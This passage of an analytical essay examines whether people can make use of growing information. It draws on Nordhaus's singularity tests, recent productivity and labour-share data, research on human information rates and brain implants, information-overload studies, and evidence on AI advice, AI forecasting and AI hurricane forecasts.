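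Growth on the supply side accelerates because people can invest output in more information capital. Suppose that at a late stage, when workers contribute almost nothing, a year's output equals 40% of the capital stock and people save a fifth of it. Capital then grows 8% a year, ignoring wear and tear. With A rising 10% a year, total growth is 18%. Output per unit of capital also rises 10% a year, so after about seven years it has doubled, and the same saving rate makes capital grow 16% a year. Total growth is then 26%, and seven years later it is 42%. Nothing comparable happens on the demand side, because the information people consume does not produce more information.

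Nordhaus was surprised enough by this result to check it with a simulation. He held labour constant, let the productivity of capital rise 10% a year, and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages eventually soared too, growing 200% a year by year 80, although labour's share of income had fallen almost to zero.

An elasticity below one is a bottleneck in the sense of Amdahl's law. At an elasticity of 0.5, the production formula that economists normally use turns into exactly that law. If labour is fixed and effective information capital grows s-fold, output becomes

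1 / ((1 − α) + α/s)

times as large, where α is capital's share at the start. With a share of one third, even an infinite amount of information capital would raise output by only half. Above an elasticity of one there is no ceiling, and the economy could produce something with no workers at all.

Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft with two pilots. Replacing one doubles the output per pilot, but replacing both makes it infinite. In terms of the effective-use assumption, a person who must read and approve what the machines produce is like the pilot who remains, because output per person stays finite.

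Simon seems to have missed this. Nordhaus quotes him as writing in 1965 that computers would, within his own time, be able to do anything a person can do, but would not greatly accelerate the rise in productivity. Nordhaus thinks the two predictions are inconsistent. Simon had assumed that capital's share of income would stay roughly constant, which rules out the accelerating case.

### The six tests

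To find out which case describes the United States, Nordhaus compared the model with six measures of the economy. He took the singularity to begin when annual growth passes 20%, which is also the rate Kurzweil's forecast implied for 2026. In the simulation, growth reached that rate when capital's share of income was about 80%.

| What the economy should show | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
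| An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Close to one, with estimates on both sides | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| A rising share of income for capital | An increase of about 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 |
| More and more capital relative to output | A slow decline since 1960 | Negative |
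| A rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, especially in intellectual property | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Faster productivity growth outside information technology, if statistics miss the improvement in computers | No general acceleration up to 2014 | Negative |

These results are from the 2017 version. Nordhaus (2021) published the final article under the same title, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the same six tests for it. In the article's opening pages, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, Nordhaus calls the conclusion that the singularity is not near "tentative".

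The elasticity matters most, and the evidence on it is the weakest. For US businesses from 1948 to 2014, Nordhaus estimated the elasticity at 1.08 if technology had favoured neither capital nor labour, and at 0.66 if he allowed for a steady bias. Other economists' estimates ranged from 0.7 for American manufacturing to 1.25 for a group of countries. Depending on which estimate is used, the model predicts either stagnation or explosive growth.

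The decline in capital relative to output may not count against a singularity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped this measure from its list because the ratio could move either way. It might rise at first, if machines multiply before they raise output much, and would probably fall later as each unit of capital produces more and more. The ratio also falls in the late stage of Nordhaus's model, unless statisticians fully adjust the amount of capital for its improving quality.

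Varian had argued that official figures miss an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy 77% of information technology, so if airlines, say, were getting much better computers than the statistics recorded, their own productivity would appear to rise rapidly, and it had not. That leaves consumers' purchases, which are about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus supposed that the statistics understate improvement in these products by 10% a year, surely too much, and calculated that this would make total productivity growth look 0.025 percentage points too low. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, ten times his figure. An error of that size would be noticeable when productivity is growing by 1% a year, but correcting it would still leave growth far below 20%.

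From 1987 to 2014, productivity in making computers and electronics rose 8% a year, and no other industry stood out. Businesses that bought the vastly improved computers became more productive at only an ordinary pace. This is consistent with firms being able to make only limited use of extra computing, though they may also have had little need for it.

### Productivity and labour's share in 2026

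Modern AI arrived after Nordhaus's data ended, so more recent figures should be a fairer test. US output per hour outside farming rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (first estimated at 2.1%), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly rates vary widely, so a longer comparison is more useful. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

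Economists disagree about the cause of the improvement. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thinks AI is starting a revival. According to Fortune (2026), he has found that many businesses still use AI only minimally, while a small group of "power users" hand entire processes to AI agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks. If he is right, the gains come from delegating work to AI, and most firms have yet to see them. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests instead that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus shrink, which raises output per worker without any new technology.

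Labour's share of income has changed more. It fell from 63.9% of output in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports a similar low for the economy as a whole, in records that go back to 1929.

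Nordhaus counted everything that does not go to labour as capital's share. By that measure, capital's share is now 47.3%. It has risen by about 0.42 points a year since 2000, although revisions to the data make that figure approximate. At that rate, it will reach 80% a little after 2100, almost exactly when Nordhaus expected. Labour's share fell faster in 2026, by about one point between the first and third quarters. If that pace continued, capital's share would reach 80% around 2043, but half a year is a very poor basis for a forecast.

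A falling labour share is also weak evidence about AI, because many other things can cause it. Much of the fall happened before language models existed. Nordhaus warned that housing and faulty measurement might explain a large part of the earlier rise in capital's share. Higher profits could also explain some of the fall. Non-financial corporations' profits per unit of output rose 18.7% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, but companies can raise profits by charging more as well as by replacing people.

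The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators, three of which come from Nordhaus's list in some form. In its July 2026 update, it found no decisive evidence of a transformation. It rated six indicators neutral, including growth in output and productivity, and four as mild evidence, including interest rates and electricity generation. It rated only two as strong evidence: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets.

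The strong ratings do not necessarily show acceleration. The lab compares recent figures with the level that each indicator's earlier trend had reached in 2010, so a share that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually count as strong evidence. Both of these shares were already rising before 2020, and the lab describes each as continuing its historical trend.

### Hanson's criticism and the missing number

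The economist Robin Hanson reviewed Nordhaus's work in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. He counted four failures among six predictions. His count excluded the elasticity itself, and he thought the best estimates of it were below one. He concluded that this particular model had failed, but not that a singularity was impossible. He called the work a good standard for future efforts and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model that fitted the data better.

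Hanson also pointed out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes, with A rising 10% a year throughout. Good's argument was about the rate of innovation, which Nordhaus holds constant. An economy could therefore fail all six tests and still be close to Good's singularity if the machines were improving themselves inside a few laboratories and had not yet affected national statistics.

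A participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* took the lack of productivity growth and the century-long extrapolations as evidence against a singularity soon. On economic arguments alone, this person would have put the chance of one by 2100 at under half, but still saw a meaningful probability of one much earlier. The discussion also included the objection that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of recent data.

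Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, starts from a much longer history. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, but the growth of world output has accelerated enormously over the last 10,000. For most of that time, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which led to more output. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so the supply of human attention no longer increased whenever the economy grew. Machines that could do people's work would restore this feedback, because a growing economy can build more of them.

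That argument, like Nordhaus's, depends on whether AI can replace labour, and a reliable estimate of the elasticity of substitution between them is hard to find. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab does not track the elasticity even for capital in general, because timely and consistent estimates are difficult to maintain and interpret. Nordhaus calculated how readily businesses had swapped different kinds of information capital for other capital from 2000 to 2015, and got 1.25 for software but only 0.60 for computers. Neither figure measures how well a machine replaces a worker, and both come from a period when software could not read a contract or write a program.

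In his model, wages grow at the rate of productivity growth divided by the elasticity. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity grew 2.4% and real hourly pay 0.7% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which would imply an elasticity of about 3.4. This calculation is too crude to be an estimate, because it uses a single year, attributes the whole gap between productivity and pay growth to technology when some of it may come from higher profit margins, and adjusts pay for consumer prices instead of the prices that firms charge. If the gap were that large every year, though, the model would be firmly in its explosive case.

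In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate how much growth would justify current investment. They find an expected long-term rate of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. That would be roughly three times the recent growth of productivity and about a third of Nordhaus's threshold. The estimate reflects firms' expectations, and firms have misjudged new technology before.

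Nordhaus saw no reason why the elasticity should be constant, and found signs that it had risen. In the nineteenth century, people who could add up long columns of figures in their heads were in great demand, but calculating machines replaced them completely. This did not cause explosive economic growth, because adding was a small part of the economy's work and people moved to other tasks. Nordhaus wrote that for computers to take over the rest, AI would have to do everything people do, including treating patients, reading bedtime stories and selecting presidential candidates. Software can already read a bedtime story aloud, but whether it takes over such tasks depends partly on whether parents and voters let it, which cannot be determined from past prices.

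## How much information one person can take in and use

Researchers have spent decades directly measuring how much information people can take in and use, which economic statistics show only indirectly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gathers results from laboratory experiments, office work and competitive games, and concludes that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second.

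A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty well-chosen questions can single out one thing from about a million (2²⁰). If the guesser in a game of Twenty Questions usually wins, the other player must have picked from about a million possibilities. That choice amounts to about 20 bits, made in the few seconds allowed, so the rate is 10 bits a second or less.

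Zheng and Meister apply the same reasoning to work. They count the different things a person could do in the next second, allowing for some being more likely than others and ignoring differences that do not matter to the task. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is about 10 bits a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry about 4.8 bits and the rate would be 48 bits a second. Typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they have to type random letters. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist can produce around 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is roughly 2¹⁰, or 10 bits.

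Finger speed does not seem to explain the figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, inspecting the cube took about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits per second, while hardly moving.

| Task | Bits per second |
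|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response in laboratory tests | about 5 |
| Tetris, at a high rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| StarCraft, at a professional level | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
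| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The senses collect far more information than people express in their behaviour. A cone, one of the cells in the eye that detect colour, can transmit about 270 bits a second. Each eye has six million cones, which together can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of sensory input to behaviour at about 100 million to one, and think it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

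At 10 bits a second, someone who took in information continuously for a hundred years would acquire about 4 gigabytes. If the world's supply of information doubles every year, the share that one person can use halves every year. This does not refute the effective-use assumption, because bits do not measure importance. A central bank governor's choice between raising interest rates and leaving them alone is a single bit, and better information could make that bit much more valuable. But the governor cannot read all the world's economic data, so something else has to reduce it to that choice.

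### What counts as a bit

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Sauerbrei had already criticized Zheng and Meister in The New York Times (2024) for leaving out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He thought that counting them would give a vastly higher rate.

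Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, roughly estimates that describing a person's posture takes 465 bits a second. The estimate is based on 14 major groups of joints, each with only ten possible positions, updated ten times a second. It treats every position as equally likely and unrelated to the one before, but a knee that is bent now will be bent at nearly the same angle a tenth of a second later. Estimating the information in typing from the number of keys on the keyboard would be the same mistake. The real figure for posture must therefore be lower, though it could still be well above 10 bits a second.

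Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, measure information even more strictly. They argue that only the brain's processing of surprises should count, because it can encode predictable input using almost no resources. When people tracked something by eye and hand, the rate measured this way rose with the task's difficulty. Some apparent limits may therefore be choices about how much effort a task deserves. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. They estimated that the mental process that selects and prioritises information can handle only 3 to 4 bits a second.

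The figure of 10 bits a second is rough. Zheng and Meister's figures cover a tenfold range, and estimates for language include 39 bits a second for speaking and 13 for listening. Much of the gap between those two estimates probably comes from different ways of estimating how predictable language is. But even 50 bits a second is a tiny fraction of what the senses receive.

The narrow definition is the right one for asking whether people can use unlimited information, because the question concerns information that people read and think about, not the signals they use to keep their balance. Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and memories, calling the argument there "pretty airtight".

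The narrow measure also leaves out understanding. A typist who copies a chapter of biochemistry without understanding it scores the same 10 bits a second as a biochemist who copies it at the same speed. The biochemist gets more from each bit because a short message can call up a large body of knowledge that sender and receiver already share (Jiang, 2026, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*). People can therefore make better use of a narrow channel by learning more beforehand, but that learning has to come through the same channel.

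### Getting signals out of a brain

Elon Musk has said that people have "a bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow for communicating with a computer. He founded the implant company Neuralink partly to solve it. Zheng and Meister call this belief the Musk illusion. Because a person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, the mind seems to be doing all of them at once, held back only by the mouth and hands. They predict that Musk's brain will communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that a telephone would be enough for that.

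The forecast that Nordmann criticised, that brain signals would match the speed of speech by 2020, can now be checked against results. The rate was 40 bits a minute in 2006, twenty times the 2002 rate, and two more such increases would have brought it to 16,000 by 2014. Comfortable speech at 160 words a minute needs only about 6,400, based on Nordmann's figure of eight bits per letter. The 2020 date was therefore cautious by the standards of exponential extrapolation.

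Zheng and Meister count one bit a letter, which puts the 2006 rate at less than 0.1 bits a second. In 2021 an implant decoded a paralysed person's attempted handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. In 2023 another decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, which is about 5 bits a second and roughly 40% of the speed of comfortable speech.

More recent systems have not exceeded the 62 words a minute reached in 2023, but they have improved in other ways. In 2025 Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues reported an implant that turned attempted speech into a synthetic voice almost immediately, at about 47 words a minute. The same year, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that a man with the degenerative disease ALS had used a speech implant at home for about two years, at about 56 words a minute. Daily use at home is a bigger achievement than a slightly higher speed in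 a laboratory. In 2026 Justin Jude and colleagues reported that a paralysed participant could type 110 characters a minute by attempting finger movements on an imaginary keyboard.

Brain–computer interfaces are hard to compare because researchers seldom report their speed. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reviewed 112 studies of implants and found that only 18 reported communication speed and nine reported information transfer rate. Devices that need no surgery can be much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested one as a pointing device and measured 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second, compared with about 5 or 6 for a mouse.

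The recent implants avoid much of the tedium that Nordmann complained of, because patients try to speak or write and the software interprets the signals that would have moved their muscles. For the same reason, the implants are unlikely to be much faster than speech, since they decode the commands for speaking and the person still has to decide what to say.

An implant can record much more than its user means to express. Paradromics announced in 2025 that one of its devices had transmitted more than 200 bits a second from the brains of sheep. The sheep listened to tones, and software identified the tones from their brain activity. This is a useful test of the hardware, but it doesn't measure how much information a user can deliberately express.

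Jiang distinguishes three quantities people tend to confuse: the signals an interface can record, the brain states software can recognise in them, and what the person confirms as their own expression. A better implant might detect a word the user considered and rejected, or an action they prepared and cancelled. The more of these possible expressions it detects, the more somebody has to confirm.

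Software can reduce that work by predicting what the user wants to say. If it offers a thousand complete letters and the user picks one, the choice conveys about 10 bits, however long the letter is. This makes communication much faster when measured in words, but the software does most of the writing. Zheng and Meister recommend the same arrangement for paralysed people who can speak. Such a person could direct a robotic exoskeleton with a few words and leave the details to the machine.

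### Getting understanding in

For someone who can speak, the more important question is whether an implant could help them take in more information. Attempts to treat blindness with implants have been discouraging. Some eye diseases destroy the light-sensitive cells but leave the optic nerve intact, so engineers implanted electrodes that stimulate the nerve cells directly with signals from a camera. According to Zheng and Meister, after decades of work all the patients remained legally blind, and the main companies went out of business. A computer that describes the scene in words works better, although it sends only a tiny fraction of the data.

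Researchers can send some information into the brain by electrical stimulation. *What limits the performance of current invasive brain machine interfaces?* (2014) discusses an experiment in which stimulation gave monkeys an artificial sense of texture when they touched a target. In some cases a monkey could tell within 0.35 seconds whether the target was the right one. One yes-or-no answer in that time is between 2.5 and 3 bits a second, which is slower than reading.

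Jiang doubts that any implant could install a skill. Playing the piano depends on the player's hand size, finger strength, and years of hearing and correcting mistakes. A pattern of activity from one pianist's brain would not fit another pianist's body. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but would not replace it.

This argument is less relevant to the effective-use assumption than it first appears, because a minister reading economic forecasts needs facts and judgement rather than manual skill. Jiang sets aside whether an interface could write purely factual knowledge into a brain. If it could, the new facts would still have to compete for attention with everything else the person knows. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although anyone who could examine a hundred together would have a huge advantage. The neuroscientist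 Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can overcome the limit.

Nobody knows why people can think about only one thing at a time, so nobody can show that the limit is permanent. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains evolved to steer animals, which can move in only one direction at once. If that is right, Kurzweil's enhanced people would need a different way of thinking as well as more connections. Zheng and Meister do not expect machines to be limited in this way. They predict that once people no longer drive, engineers will rebuild the roads for vehicles that think at thousands of bits a second, and people will be better off avoiding them.

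### Horse races and football games

Even a slow reader could keep making better decisions if each new fact helped. In the early 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic tested whether more facts help, using eight experienced handicappers, who predict horse races from the horses' records. Each handicapper chose the facts he considered most useful. Slovic then gave him data on 40 past races, with the names removed, and asked him to predict the results from his top 5 facts, then from 10, 20 and 40.

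On average, the handicappers were no more accurate with 40 facts than with 5. As they received more facts, three became less accurate, two improved, and three stayed the same, but all of them became steadily more confident. According to the figures usually given in popular accounts, they picked the winner about 17% of the time with either 5 or 40 facts, while their confidence rose from 19%, close to their actual accuracy, to 34%.

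Tsai, Klayman and Hastie found a similar pattern in three studies (*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, 2008). In one, people who knew college football well predicted the results of games without being told which teams were playing (described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). As they received more information, their confidence increased more than their accuracy. Tsai and colleagues think people fail to allow for how little of the extra information they can use.

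These results count against the effective-use assumption, but they have a weakness as tests of human capacity. Slovic's handicappers received their favourite facts first. If those five already contained most of what anyone could learn about the race, the other 35 could not have helped even a perfect reader. To find out, one would have to check whether a good statistical model predicted the winners better with 40 facts than with 5. If it did, the handicappers were missing something useful. Otherwise, the races were just hard to predict, and the handicappers' only mistake was growing more confident as they received more facts.

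That failure matters in practice, because people who feel more certain will place larger bets or dismiss good advice. Extra information can also do direct harm. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) reports an experiment with real bets in which fans earned less money when they knew the names of the teams, but still believed that the names helped them.

Other evidence favours gathering more information. In three studies of estimates and predictions, *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* found that people who were more willing to consider alternatives collected more information and performed better. These participants had some control over how much they gathered, whereas Slovic decided how much his handicappers would see. People are more likely to use a fact they looked for than one of 20 extra statistics they were given at once.

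### Detergent, rice and jam

Consumer researchers had the same argument in the 1970s. In two papers from 1974, Jacob Jacoby, Donald Speller and Carol Kohn Berning varied the number of brands they described to shoppers and the number of facts they gave about each. The first study used detergent, and the second used rice and prepared dinners, with 192 housewives. The researchers asked the shoppers to describe their ideal product, and counted a choice as correct if it was the brand closest to that ideal. They concluded that people with more information felt more satisfied and more certain, but made worse choices.

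J. Edward Russo reanalysed the data later that year in *More Information Is Better* and came to the opposite conclusion. A shopper choosing at random finds the best of 4 brands 25% of the time, but the best of 16 only about 6% of the time. Part of the effect that the original analysis attributed to information came from this extra difficulty. Once Russo allowed for chance, shoppers with more information did better.

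Suppose, for example, that shoppers find the best brand 50% of the time among 4 and 30% of the time among 16. Their success rate is 20 percentage points lower with 16 brands, but it is nearly five times what they would achieve by chance, compared with twice for 4 brands. Neither comparison measures how good their purchases are. If the quality of brands is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 4 will average 80 and the third-best of 16 will average 82, so a shopper who misses the two best of 16 can still buy a better brand than the best of 4.

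Jacoby concluded in 1984 that researchers can overload consumers with information in an experiment, but that consumers in a shop generally stop reading before they are overloaded. Stopping protects them from confusion, but it also means that any further information has no effect on them.

Too many options might still discourage people from choosing at all. In the best-known experiment, from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery shop with either 6 jams or 24. The table attracted 60% of passing customers when it had 24 jams and 40% when it had 6. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. So about 2 of every 100 people who walked past bought jam when there were 24 to choose from, compared with 12 when there were 6.

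Other researchers often failed to find such an effect. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants, and found an average effect of almost exactly zero, with large differences between experiments. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results and tried to explain those differences. They found that choice overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, the decision was difficult, people did not know what they wanted, or they were trying to choose instead of browsing.

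Overload can therefore be real in particular conditions even if the average effect is zero. Those conditions are common where a technology is new, which counts against the effective-use assumption. Someone buying jam already knows the common flavors, but someone choosing among unfamiliar medical treatments has neither settled preferences nor an easy way to compare the options.

### Advice from AI

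An AI adviser could solve the problem of reading speed by reading the whole stream and giving a person only its recommendation, but the person would still have to judge when the recommendation was right. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was the better of the two, but the combination tended to improve on both when the person was better, presumably because such people could tell which suggestions to ignore.

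The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so nearly all of them tested older kinds of AI, but studies of chatbots have often found the same difficulty. In a 2024 experiment, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for doctors with only their usual resources. When the researchers used GPT-4 without a doctor, it scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Even experts who could consult GPT-4 therefore gained little of the improvement its answers could have given them.

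Members of the public lost even more. In a 2025 study, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Chatbots working directly from the descriptions identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that could use any source they liked. Users often left out important details, and did not always recognise the correct answer when the chatbot gave it. Better chatbots might solve the first problem by asking more questions.

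But advice sometimes helps. In another experiment by Goh and colleagues, published in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that people who could consult a language model while forecasting events were roughly a quarter more accurate than a control group with a weaker assistant. So people can make good use of a machine's advice, but in these studies they did not do better than a good machine on its own. As machines improve, each correction a person makes becomes more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.

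### Machines that read and forecast for themselves

Forecasting is a good test of how AI performs when no person is involved in its decisions, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI programs search for information and submit probabilities without human help. It compares a team of ten of the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score against the professionals for each season. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

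| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935, where researchers usually look for a value below 0.05). But the best individuals are still ahead of the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

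Teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of ten, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Even where reading takes almost no effort, someone has to leave out the poor forecasts.

People and bots compete on the same questions in the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held first place and five of the top ten places in August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AFP reported in October that AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September.

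Results like these depend on the choice of opponents. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against all 1,130 people in the spring Cup, and also 33rd against only the 54 who had answered most of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It gives the example of a question about the Federal Reserve, on which superforecasters rightly ignored dramatic news that had moved the markets. It also cites the large lead that professionals had held over bots in Metaculus's tournaments, but the 2026 results have largely undercut that argument.

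The bots can read far more than 10 bits a second, but they have only matched the accuracy of people who cannot. Reading speed probably isn't what limits accuracy on many of these questions. One question in the spring tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. In January, nobody could have looked up the answer, because most of the customers had not yet collected their cars.

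Machines have a clearer advantage in how many questions they can answer. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the bots were scored on 297 questions. The professionals forecast 99 of them, presumably because their time costs more.

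## Hurricane forecasts: when better information is used

Hurricane forecasts, unlike those in a Metaculus tournament, require people to make decisions. When a hurricane approaches the United States, officials have a few days to decide whether to order an evacuation, and the damage afterwards gives some evidence of how well everyone used the forecast. Most of that evidence supports the effective-use assumption, at least in its weaker form.

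### From satellites to an evacuation order

Forecasting starts with observations from satellites, aircraft and surface instruments. Weather agencies combine them into an estimate of the whole atmosphere's state, called an analysis. Computer models then use the analysis to calculate how the weather will develop. Traditional models solve the equations of moving air and heat on supercomputers, while AI models learn patterns from decades of past analyses. Specialists at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami compare the results, look at live data from the storm, and publish a single official forecast every six hours.

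The table follows the information through these stages, using Google DeepMind's AI model as the example.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Observations from around the world | 84 quantities at about a million points, or some 87 million numbers |
| AI model | Two analyses, six hours apart | Up to 1,000 scenarios, each with 17 numbers per storm for every six hours |
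| Hurricane specialists | Several models and live data | One track, with the storm's strength and size |
| Warning | The official forecast | Whether a stretch of coast should expect hurricane-force winds |
| Evacuation order | The forecast and the warning | Leave or stay |

This arrangement meets Simon's condition, because it saves officials more reading than it creates. Without the NHC, a county's emergency manager would have to compare models that can disagree about which state a storm will hit. The NHC also keeps the manager's reading from growing with the data. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company went from 50 scenarios per storm in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026, but the official forecast still has one track.

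Condensing the data this much can hide important information. The NHC's best-known map shows a cone that should contain the path of the storm's centre about two-thirds of the time. The cone's width is based on forecast errors from recent years, so it is no wider for a storm that is unusually hard to predict. Dangerous winds can also reach far outside it. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) found that emergency spending by FEMA, the federal disaster agency, follows forecasts of wind but hardly responds to forecasts of rain. Yet flooding, from rain and from the sea, causes about 60% of hurricane damage. Molina and Rudik suggest that officials may neglect rain because the familiar Category 1 to 5 scale measures only wind.

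### What AI has added

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2026) reports tests of the DeepMind model on storms from 2023 to 2025. On average, its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that had previously taken about a decade. Five days ahead, it misplaced the storm's centre by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading global model. It also predicted wind speeds better than a specialised American hurricane model, although it used much coarser data.

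The researchers trained the model on about 20 terabytes of analyses and a table of nearly 5,000 past storms that takes up only about 10 megabytes. Although the table was about one two-millionth of the data, learning from it improved long-range track forecasts by the equivalent of six hours' extra warning. The table was this useful because experts had spent years carefully compiling its records.

The model can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, but the forecast arrives about six and a half hours after the observations because the model cannot start until the analysis is ready. A much faster model would therefore save less than a minute, as Amdahl's law implies. Alet and colleagues hope that future systems will work directly from raw observations.

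Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compares DeepMind's model with the NHC's human forecasters over the 2026 season up to 6 September, in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's track forecasts beat the NHC's official ones by as much as 30% at five days, and its intensity forecasts were about as good. The advantage at long range matters because officials start evacuations three to five days ahead (Fortune, 2025). In its first live test, Hurricane Erin in 2025, the model had done best at 72 hours or less.

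Hurricane Isaias, which struck near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm on 9 October 2026, was the clearest example. Conventional models first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, but the main physics-based systems predicted it at least 24 hours too late (Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, 2026). James Franklin, who compiled the season's results, and Wallace Hogsett, whose company analysed Isaias, are co-authors of the *Nature* paper. However, other meteorologists can repeat the comparisons because the forecasts and the storms' actual tracks are public.

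The official forecasts were less accurate than DeepMind's even though NHC forecasters could see DeepMind's. This resembles the experiments in which people with an AI adviser did worse than the AI alone, but the forecasters gave up some accuracy on purpose. A model's forecast can shift back and forth every six or twelve hours. Forecasters wait to see whether a shift lasts before they follow it, because a county cannot order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it in the afternoon without great cost. During Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had by far the smallest track errors, but its early forecasts shifted much more than the NHC's. A steadier and slightly less accurate forecast may well lead to better decisions, but the public still loses some of the new accuracy because people cannot change their plans as quickly as a model updates its forecast.

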